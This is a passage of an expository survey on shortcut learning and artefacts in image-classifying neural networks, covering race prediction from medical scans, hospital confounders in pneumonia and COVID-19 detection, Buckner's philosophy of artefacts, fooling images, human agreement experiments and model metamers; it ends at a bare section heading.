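### Self-reported race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks could predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They define race as a social category and note that people vary more genetically within races than between them. Radiologists generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan.

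The networks had to label chest X-rays by whether the patient was Asian, Black or White. Their AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on new images from the collection they had trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on images from other hospitals. Networks could also tell Black from White patients in chest CT scans and mammograms. The AUC for CT scans was 0.96 in the original collection and 0.87 to 0.90 in others. The AUC for mammograms was 0.81.

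Black and White patients differ on average in body build, bone density and the diseases they have, so a network might infer race from one of these. Gichoya and colleagues checked how well simple statistical models could predict race from such facts alone, and how well networks did when an image no longer contained them:

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
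| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with no disease found | 0.91–0.95 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Complete chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 |

The researchers then degraded the images. When a filter removed the broad shading and kept only fine detail, radiologists could not recognise the pictures as X-rays, but networks could still predict race from them. Networks also did better than chance on X-rays reduced to four by four pixels. Given only a ninth of an image, they usually predicted race almost as well as from the whole. The information they used was spread across the image and present in both coarse and fine detail.

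These controls show that none of the suspected explanations is enough by itself. They don't rule out a combination of many weak clues, including some that hospital records don't contain, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that such a combination could be partly responsible. When they trained a network on data in which the races had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease might therefore contribute more than the other controls suggest, or a smaller training set might explain the drop.

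Work from 2026 puts more weight on how hospitals take the images. *RadDiff* (2026) trained a vision transformer on 15,000 chest X-rays, divided equally among three racial groups. It then selected the scans of White and Asian patients that the model classified with more than 95 per cent confidence, and used a system that describes in ordinary language how two sets of images differ. It concluded that non-biological confounders largely explain the predictions. This evidence is indirect, because the classifier may not use the differences that the system describes. A direct test would change the suspected cue and check whether the prediction changed too.

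In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cropped chest X-rays to a box around the lungs. They found that networks then relied less on race in their diagnoses and diagnosed just as well. This fits Gichoya and colleagues' finding that networks predicted race better from the rest of the image than from the lungs. Networks may still have been able to detect race in the cropped images.

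In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between the groups. Hearts are known to differ with age and sex, whereas standard ultrasound measurements vary little with race. The case for a real anatomical signal in the heart is therefore stronger for sex than for race.

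### Identifying the hospital instead of the disease

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2 per cent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent at Indiana University's network. A classifier trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from both, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

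The network scored lower on each training hospital's images alone than on both sets combined, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined score can be higher than both because it also depends on comparisons between patients from different hospitals. About 91 per cent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80 per cent of those without it came from NIH. A rule could therefore ignore the lungs and simply rank every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image. It would order a random image with pneumonia and a random image without it correctly 73 per cent of the time and wrongly 2 per cent of the time. In the other 25 per cent, both images come from the same hospital and tie. Counting ties as half right gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

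A network can follow the rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained another network to do so, and it misidentified only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. But the network did not need the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in its final map of an NIH image indicated NIH with at least 95 per cent probability.

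One network even distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The researchers had to look through the images by hand before they noticed that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed.

Zech and colleagues built five data sets of 20,000 patients to show that differences between hospitals affect pneumonia predictions. In each set, half the patients came from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and 5 per cent overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

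| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH (%) | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a scan's hospital was unrelated to whether the patient had the disease, the network did equally well on scans from inside and outside the training hospitals. As the hospital became more predictive of the disease, performance inside rose and performance outside tended to fall. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09, but the gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in all four unbalanced cases.

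This experiment is strong evidence that networks can use the hospital a scan came from as a shortcut. The original classifier still had some ability to detect pneumonia, though its score of 0.931 greatly exaggerated it. Its AUC at Indiana was 0.815, which is well above chance and higher than the AUCs of networks trained only at NIH (0.725) or only at Mount Sinai (0.756).

### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

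In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed the kind of data set these groups had used. It had 408 positive images, taken from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Because the positives and negatives came from different sources, any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

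The network did very well on new images from the same sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. When trained on the Spanish images instead, it also performed well on images from that region and poorly on images from elsewhere, even though the positives and negatives now came from one region.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. A smaller network and a simple linear classifier built on ready-made features showed the same drop, which suggests that the network's complexity was not the cause. The drop also remained when the researchers counted as positive only those images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it was probably not caused by Spanish patients who tested positive without visible signs in their lungs.

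They then looked for the shortcut. Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the letters that mark left and right, the image corners, and arrows that journals had printed on their figures. Next they trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, but also altered the side markers and the brightness of the borders.

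Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. When they swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative image, the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up to the top edge, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the classifier's performance.

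*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) used richer data and still found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. Better data collection can remove at least some opportunities for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each built to detect one particular shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

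### Why prediction is not enough

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) wrote about adversarial examples and protein folding, but his argument also applies to medical scans. He starts from Ilyas and colleagues' finding that patterns people can't see may predict the correct label on new photographs. Such patterns can't be random noise, because noise would not keep predicting anything. They therefore seem to be real properties of the objects in the pictures.

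Buckner thinks this conclusion comes too quickly. A pattern created by an instrument or a method of processing, which he calls an artefact, can still be a reliable guide to something in the world. One of his examples is his own migraine aura, a jagged shimmering shape that spreads across his field of vision. When he lived in Germany, he had these auras only while cycling through a particular forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. An aura was therefore a completely reliable sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though nothing in the forest was jagged or shimmering.

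Buckner uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to illustrate why predictive success can't separate real properties from the rest. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things that are green before some time t, say the start of 2050, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally. But the two claims imply different colours for emeralds in 2050.

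Goodman argued that we cannot dismiss grue as suspicious just because its definition mentions a date. He added "bleen", for things that are blue before t or green after it. People who had grown up with grue and bleen would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, so to them our word would be the one that depended on a date. Goodman concluded that we prefer green only because it is entrenched in our habits of classification.

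The early COVID-19 data created a practical version of this puzzle. The images that showed a patient with COVID-19 were exactly those that came from the collection of published figures, just as the same emeralds are both green and grue before t. However long the network trained on those images, they gave it no basis for learning one property rather than the other, whereas doctors choose the disease because they know what X-rays are for.

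The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that some similarities strike us as natural because ancestors who noticed them were more likely to survive and have children. On this account, we have some reason to trust our sense of which things belong together, and to prefer green to grue.

Buckner accepts that much but points out that a sense of similarity can have helped our ancestors without features outside it being useless to science. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually abandon this inherited sense. Quine's argument seems even weaker for medical scans, since people did not evolve to read X-rays. A radiologist's failure to notice a pattern is therefore poor evidence that it isn't there.

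Colour vision shows how people can miss a real pattern. Most people have three types of colour-detecting cone cell in the retina, while many animals have four. A bird with four may see a brilliant patch in another bird's plumage where we see only dull, uniform colour, and that patch may explain why a mating display works. Buckner is willing to call such colours real patterns in the plumage. A network that identifies a person's sex from a retinal image might be detecting a real pattern, as the bird does, or its evidence might be more like the migraine aura.

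### Artefacts that carry information

An artefact can still be useful to someone who understands its origin. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect might think the horn itself had changed. Someone who knows that motion towards or away from the listener shifts the frequency can work out speed from the shift, as weather forecasters do.

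Buckner's closest comparison with a neural network is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series builds a signal out of smooth waves, and has trouble where the signal jumps. Take a square wave that jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0. Its approximation with n waves is

f_n(x) = (4/π) · [sin x + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + … + sin((2n − 1)x)/(2n − 1)]

After the jump, this sum rises above 1 and first peaks at x = π/(2n). The peak is 1.182 high at x = 0.314 with five waves, and 1.179 high at x = 0.013 with 125. Adding waves moves the peak towards the jump but hardly lowers it, so the overshoot stays at about 9 per cent of the jump, whose size here is 2.

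The overshoot therefore shows very well where the jump is, but gives a false value for the signal beside it. Buckner imagines applying the method to an electrical recording of the heart. The overshoot could help a doctor measure the rhythm, because it accentuates the sudden changes in each beat, but it could cause a serious error if the doctor needed the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

Neural networks also transform a signal many times and may leave similar traces. Some networks that generate pictures left a faint checkerboard pattern on them. Researchers traced the pattern to a step in which the network enlarges a small internal image by moving a filter across it, and to how far the filter moves each time. Once they knew the cause, they could replace the step and remove most of the pattern. Buckner wants a comparable theory for classifiers.

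### Applying Buckner's tests to the scans

His first proposal is a taxonomy that sorts features by whether they reliably predict the label, whether people can recognise them and, if people can't, whether they belong to the data or come from the processing. Goh's distinction between combined weak clues and contaminated features is an early step towards such a taxonomy.

In the pneumonia study, the hospital's signature predicts disease only as long as the patients come from the same hospitals, so it is not a reliable predictor. The race signal is more reliable, since it still works at other hospitals. The metal token and the reversed shades of grey were visible to people, and the researchers who missed them had not been looking for them, so a feature that people overlook is not necessarily alien.

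The token is a real object that a technician put in front of the machine, and the X-ray recorded it accurately, so it is not an artefact in Buckner's sense either. It can still mislead a network meant to diagnose pneumonia. Shortcuts and artefacts therefore overlap but are not the same, and a feature can exist outside the network and still be a poor basis for a diagnosis.

Buckner borrows his second test, triangulation, from sociology. Sociologists can't fully trust any single survey method, so they study the same question with several quite different methods and trust an answer more if it recurs. For networks, this means training many architectures with different settings on the same data and checking whether the same feature appears.

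Three architectures predicted race from Emory University's chest X-rays with AUCs from 0.97 to 0.99, so the signal is unlikely to come from a quirk of one design. But similar scores don't prove that the networks used the same feature, and no one can compare the features directly until someone isolates them. The two high scores reported above for predicting sex from retinal photographs both come from Inception-v3, so they don't show whether other architectures can do the same.

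In the COVID-19 experiments, three quite different classifiers showed the same drop in performance in new hospitals because they had all learned from images with the same flaw. Counting agreement between architectures as evidence of a real signal would therefore have supported the shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not confined to certain architectures and that more data doesn't necessarily fix it. Varying the network can expose an artefact of the network, but researchers also have to vary the hospitals, machines and patients to expose a flaw in the data.

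Gichoya and colleagues tested their networks on scans from other hospitals and found that they could still identify a patient's race. The networks could also do so when the images came from a single type of machine or a single hospital site. External tests can still miss a shortcut that works in every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, in scans from hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women had COVID-19 in every hospital, a network could use sex as a shortcut for detecting the disease and pass the external test.

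The same could happen with race if hospitals tended to position or expose patients of different races differently, and the three chest X-ray collections all come from the United States. Gichoya and colleagues reply that in two of the collections every patient went through the same locations and procedures, presumably regardless of race. *RadDiff* disputes how far this rules out such differences. The disagreement will probably last until someone can name a candidate feature and alter it.

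Altering a feature is another of Buckner's tests. Medicine could prevent his migraine aura without changing the forest, which shows that the aura was not part of the forest. If intervening on a feature produces the changes that a theory of the object predicts, the feature is less likely to be a mere artefact. Editing a scan tests only whether the network relies on the feature. DeGrave and colleagues could swap the side markers because they had a good idea of what to swap. With sex and race, researchers have mostly removed whole regions or types of detail and found that enough information remained elsewhere.

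### Whether an artefact depends on the purpose

Buckner admits the word "artefact" is hard to define. If it means a pattern that the processing creates, then a pattern's origin determines whether it is an artefact. But engineers often use the word for patterns they don't want, and what they want depends on the job. His example is the *Star Trek* films of J. J. Abrams, who deliberately filled scenes with lens flares. A photographer might remove the same flares as defects.

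The features of an X-ray that reveal which hospital it came from can also help or mislead, depending on the task. They could help an archivist find misfiled images, but they can mislead a network meant to detect pneumonia. Zech and colleagues give the harder case of a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, so tubes often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition. A network that detected the tubes might do well in every hospital and be of some use in sorting old records. In an emergency department, however, it could label patients with collapsed lungs as healthy because they had not yet been given tubes.

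Ben Ahmed and colleagues define a confounding feature as any feature that a person would clearly rule out. This works for a metal token, because people can see it and know where it came from. But the definition doesn't help with a pattern that nobody can identify. If people ruled out everything they didn't understand, they would reject real signals, like the extra colours a bird sees, along with false ones, like a migraine aura.

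A pattern may also come from the patient's body and still be unwanted. Even if anatomy explained the whole race signal, a diagnostic system could misuse it. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, in which chest X-ray classifiers wrongly marked Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men. Finding the origin of a feature can tell researchers what a network has detected, but they still have to decide whether a diagnosis should depend on that feature.

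## Nonsense patterns that networks label with confidence

Networks can give confident labels to images in which people see no object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved patterns that look like television static or abstract designs, which they called fooling images. AlexNet labelled many of them as familiar things such as robins and starfish, with more than 99 per cent confidence. None of AlexNet's labels is correct for such an image, so these images can't measure accuracy in the usual way, but they do test whether a network responds to a picture as people do.

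### Breeding an image towards a label

The method imitates evolution. A program stores one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. It picks one at random, makes random changes to it and runs the result through AlexNet. If the new image gets a higher probability for any label than the image stored under that label, it replaces the stored one. The program repeats this for thousands of generations. The method needs only the network's output probabilities, whereas the attack on the panda photograph needs gradients.

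Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the first, each pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and change independently, so the images look like static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.6 per cent, although the program reached 99 per cent for 45 of them. In the second, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sine waves, which repeat, and bell curves, which are symmetrical. The images are regular patterns, and median confidence in them after 5,000 generations was 88.1 per cent, about as high as for natural photographs.

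The second encoding can also produce recognisable pictures. Users of the website Picbreeder had evolved some by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, and AlexNet's label often matched the name that people gave the result. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that selection by AlexNet would produce recognisable pictures too, but the patterns often contained only pieces of the object. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of the sea, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeat one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly. If the network had learned the overall structure of a remote control, extra buttons should have made it less confident.

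Other networks respond to some of the same parts of these patterns. A network with the same design as the original but different starting weights gave 64 per cent of the patterns the same top label. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about 19 per cent. Choosing at random among 1,000 labels would produce agreement on about 0.1 per cent.

### Why a network can be confident about nothing

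Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between a network's scores. Scores of −7 for cat, −9 for dog and −10 for truck give the same probabilities as scores of 3, 1 and 0. If low scores for every label meant that the picture fits none of them, softmax would discard that information. A confidence of 99 per cent means that one label's score is far higher than the rest, but the picture may still be a poor match for that label.

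Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that a network can label nonsense patterns confidently because they lie far from its classification boundaries. A standard classifier learns P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an image, and its boundaries divide up all possible images, including those that look nothing like photographs. Each image that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for AlexNet consists of 196,608 numbers, and nearly every combination of those numbers looks like static. The region that a network assigns to "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. No training examples limit the network's confidence in the rest of the region, so a pattern there that is far from any boundary may get a very high probability.

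A model that also learned P(X), the probability of the image, could place less confidence in its label when the image was too improbable. In 2014, such models did not work well on data as complex as ImageNet, so Nguyen and colleagues could not test the idea.

### Guessing the label a machine gave

People might see the same resemblances as networks if they had to choose from the same labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, with eight online experiments on about 1,800 people. They told most participants about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answers.

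In the first experiment, people saw 48 of the regular patterns, one at a time. For each, they chose between AlexNet's label and one picked at random from the labels of the other 47 patterns. They chose AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time; guessing would have given 50 per cent. But someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden, so the second experiment offered AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still favoured the first choice for 71 per cent of the patterns.

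In the third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels. AlexNet's label was among their five most popular answers for 63 per cent of the patterns, compared with about 10 per cent by chance. The results hardly changed when Zhou and Firestone left the machine out of the instructions and asked "What is this?", so people's success didn't depend on guessing how a machine behaves.

For the images of static, people saw eight side by side and had to find the one that matched a label, with five photographs of what the label named for reference. They picked the right image more often than chance for all eight labels, and they improved with practice. The remaining experiments used altered digits, photographs and 3D models.

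Zhou and Firestone do not claim that people would recognise most of these images without a list of labels. They distinguish between looking like something and looking like it *is* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, without anyone thinking it is one. A person can express this difference, but a classifier can't, because it can only rank the labels on its list. Its answer of "bagel" might therefore mean no more than a person's answer of "bagel" when no other label fits better. Buckner adds that even children and adult chimpanzees find the distinction hard, and that nobody had trained the networks to make it. He suggests that the networks may be correctly identifying which objects the patterns look like to people.

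### How much of the agreement survives

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected first to how Zhou and Firestone had measured agreement. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for each of 48 patterns will match AlexNet once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that measure, 45 per cent of blindfolded people would agree with it. The measure can establish that agreement is above chance, but it says little about how large the agreement is. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of images on which a person and the network agreed. The table gives both measures, in per cent:

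| Images and choices | People above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98 | 94 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91 | 71 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88 | 79 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90 | 81 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Static: eight images for each label | 81 | 100 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
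| Altered digits: nine possible digits | 89 | 73 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87 | 100 | 73.5 | 50 |
| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 83 | 78 | 59.6 | 50 |

With 48 labels to choose from, people agreed with AlexNet on about five of the 48 patterns. That is nearly five times the chance rate, but they still disagreed on about nine patterns in ten. None of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with it on as many as half the patterns.

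People probably achieved the high score with two labels more by ruling out the unsuitable label than by recognising the right one. If they had recognised AlexNet's label for half the patterns and guessed the rest, they would have scored 75 per cent with two labels and 51 per cent with 48. They scored 74 and 10 per cent. Agreement also varied a great deal between patterns. A few, such as the one for a chain-link fence, look like the object, but 21 of the 48 produced agreement at or below chance.

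Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, people chose one of four labels for each of ten patterns. When the three alternatives to AlexNet's label were random, people agreed with AlexNet 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. A second group saw alternatives that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, AlexNet labelled a pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, which removed about six-sevenths of the original advantage over chance. AlexNet could also have chosen any of those alternatives, but it still gave its own label more than 99 per cent confidence.

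This is a problem for Buckner's suggestion. People can see the orange curve, but it gives them little reason to prefer a volcano to a table lamp, so AlexNet's label isn't simply the one people would give if they had to choose. But the experimenters picked the competing labels by eye, looking for close rivals, so 28.5 per cent is probably a low estimate of agreement, while the score with random labels is a high one.

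How often people agreed with the network also depended on the image. The original experiments had produced five patterns for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked a separate group which of the five looked most and least like the object. When the alternative labels were random, people did much better than chance on the best patterns and worse than chance on the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. In another experiment, with ten labels to choose from, people agreed with the network on about 26 per cent of images evolved for ImageNet, but no more often than chance on static-like images evolved for a network that reads handwritten digits.

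Dujmović and colleagues also made new static images that AlexNet or another network, ResNet-18, labelled with confidence. People saw a label and three images and had to pick the image that matched the label. They did no better than chance on any of the new images, so Zhou and Firestone's result with eight static images doesn't extend to static in general.

Networks often disagree with one another about fooling images, so disagreement between networks and people does not by itself prove a fundamental difference. The last experiment addressed this by using 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the label options were close competitors, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. This is the study's strongest evidence that networks share something that people lack. However, the comparison favours the networks because the researchers selected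 the images for agreement among networks, not among people.

All that remains of the original effect is that people can tell which of several unrelated labels a network gave to certain patterns. Colour, curvature and repeated shapes are enough for them to do this, and both people and networks evidently respond to these features.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020), by one of the two researchers behind the guessing experiments, makes a more general argument. It uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without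 support.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give a network human limits, such as the blurred vision that Elsayed and colleagues built into theirs. They can give people a machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Or they can give each a task that suits it. For example, people's ability to recognise an object from a crop of a photograph drops suddenly once the crop gets too small. Networks showed a sudden drop too when researchers selected crops for them, although they had seemed to decline only gradually when tested on crops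 from experiments on people.

Firestone expects some differences to remain after a fair test. His example is a set of nine convolutional networks that easily learned to judge whether two shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. The researchers who tested them blamed a basic limit of feedforward networks. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later challenged such explanations, finding that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* applies Firestone's distinction more widely and cites evidence that incidental demands of a test can also hide a language model's abilities.

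Buckner accuses critics of anthropofabulation, which means treating the human way of doing something as the standard for everyone and exaggerating how well people meet it. His examples come from animal research in which experimenters tested children on a familiar adult's lap but tested chimpanzees with strangers, through Plexiglas, and overlooked how much the setting helped the children. With fooling images, critics exaggerate by assuming that no person would call a golden blob a bagel. Zhou and Firestone found that people will do so when the other labels are worse.

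Both arguments make a strange label weaker evidence of an alien way of seeing, because a forced choice can make any observer's answer look strange. They do not show that people and networks process the images alike, and Buckner says he isn't trying to prove a deep similarity. Dujmović and colleagues also gave people a forced choice, and agreement between people and networks nearly disappeared when the labels were close rivals.

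Anthropofabulation explains only part of the case. People can tell when a picture shows nothing, and a security camera that can't has a practical defect. Whether that defect is one of performance or competence depends on what recognising a starfish includes. Buckner himself warns that researchers can define a competence in different ways, which makes a disagreement about what matters look like one about facts. If recognising starfish includes knowing when there is no starfish, a classifier that labels a nonsense pattern a starfish lacks part of the competence.

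### Networks with a label for nonsense

If networks mislabelled nonsense only because their list of labels is fixed, adding a label for nonsense should stop them calling static a robin. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second ImageNet network with a 1,001st label for fooling images, then evolved new patterns against it. The median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The extra label didn't help a network that reads digits, even after 15 rounds of adding the latest fooling images and retraining. The second ImageNet network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, because it had learned to detect a style of image more than the absence of an object.

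Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler attack. It starts with a black image and sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random number. If the probability of the target label rises, the program keeps the change, and otherwise it undoes it. The original networks faced 50,000 such attempts per label. The networks retrained with a label for fooling images faced 150,000. The results are in per cent:

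| Network | Pixels changed | Labels fooled | Median confidence | Labels fooled after retraining | Median confidence after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.4 | 89.1 | 96.9 | 92.6 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 94.2 | 99.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.6 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | over 99.9 |

The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, was the easiest to fool, although it is the newest of the three designs. Retraining stopped one of the older attacks, evolved static, on ResNet-50, whose median confidence in those images fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. The median confidence of ViT-B/16 stayed above 99 per cent.

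Adding a label for nonsense does not solve the problem, because the network learns what the label covers from particular examples and can still label other kinds of nonsense as robins. Rejecting low-confidence labels would not solve it either, since the search for nonsense images continues until the network's confidence is high. However, the networks in these tests are no longer new, and even their extra label is a crude substitute for a person's freedom to say "that's just static". Vision-language models can give that answer in words, but these results do not show whether they would.

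## Images built to separate a network's categories from ours

The program that evolved fooling images selected only for a high probability of one label. A pattern could be labelled "starfish" even if the network's inner layers responded to it quite differently than to a real starfish. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) set a stricter condition in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their images, which they call model metamers, had to produce nearly the same response as a particular photograph across a whole layer of a network. They then asked people what the images showed. The word "metamer" comes from research on colour, where it means lights that look identical but contain different wavelengths.

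### Making a model metamer

A layer that responds in the same way to two different images is invariant to the difference between them. Recognition needs some invariance, since a bear in the shade is still a bear. Suppose a layer only adds two pixel values. Values of 3 and 5 give 8, and so do 8 and 0. No later layer can tell the two pairs apart, because it receives 8 in both cases. In a feedforward network, the set of images that produce the same response as a given image can therefore grow from one layer to the next but never shrink.

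Feather and colleagues looked for members of that set in four steps:

1. Choose a layer and record the response A of all its units to a photograph, say of a bear.
2. Start a new image as random noise.
3. Record the layer's response A′ to the new image and compute the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, which is the distance between the two responses divided by the size of the first.
4. Use backpropagation to find how each pixel affects the mismatch, and change the pixels slightly to reduce it, leaving the network's weights alone.

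The program repeated the last two steps 24,000 times for each image. The match is never perfect, so the researchers compared it with the matches between a million random pairs of training images. They kept a metamer only if its match was far closer than those and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

Once one layer matches, all later layers match too, so the network labels the new image "bear". Earlier layers can respond quite differently, because the search doesn't constrain them.

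### Whether people recognise the results

If people share the network's invariances, they should also see a bear. Feather and colleagues required only that people put the metamer and the photograph in the same category, not that the two look identical, because people can notice many differences that have nothing to do with naming an object.

The test used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and chair. People saw either a photograph or one of its metamers for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons to choose a category. Guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot of the same task, people classified 89 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly.

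The first five networks were all trained on ImageNet, and three of them were among the top four on a benchmark for predicting activity in the visual cortex. Metamers from early layers mostly looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers, where many metamers look like coloured static. Their answers to these late metamers showed no reliable pattern, so the images did not consistently look like some other object. Five more networks with larger training sets gave the same result.

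People also could not recognise the late metamers of four networks trained without labels, so labels are not the cause. These networks had learned to produce similar responses to different crops of the same photograph. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make late metamers easier to recognise. The late metamers of two networks that recognise spoken words were also unrecognisable to people and sounded like noise.

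### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made metamers from every vision network that Feather and colleagues tried much easier for people to recognise, but training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not. People still recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks less often than photographs.

The evidence suggests that the networks' robustness does not explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Another comparison used two modified versions of AlexNet, one that filters out fine detail before it shrinks its internal images and one with a first stage modelled on V1. They resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised the first network's metamers far more often,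 mainly those from its middle layers. In MIT News' *Study*, Feather says of adversarial training that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

Robustness to adversarial examples does not guarantee recognisable metamers, or vice versa, because the two concern opposite errors. An adversarial example changes the network's answer when people see no change, whereas an unrecognisable metamer leaves the network's response the same when people see a completely different image. A network that answered "bear" to everything would be immune to adversarial examples, but all images would be metamers of one another at its last layer. A network that merely copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers but would recognise nothing. Feather and colleagues therefore treat failure on their test as informative but conclude little from success alone.

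### Invariances that belong to one network

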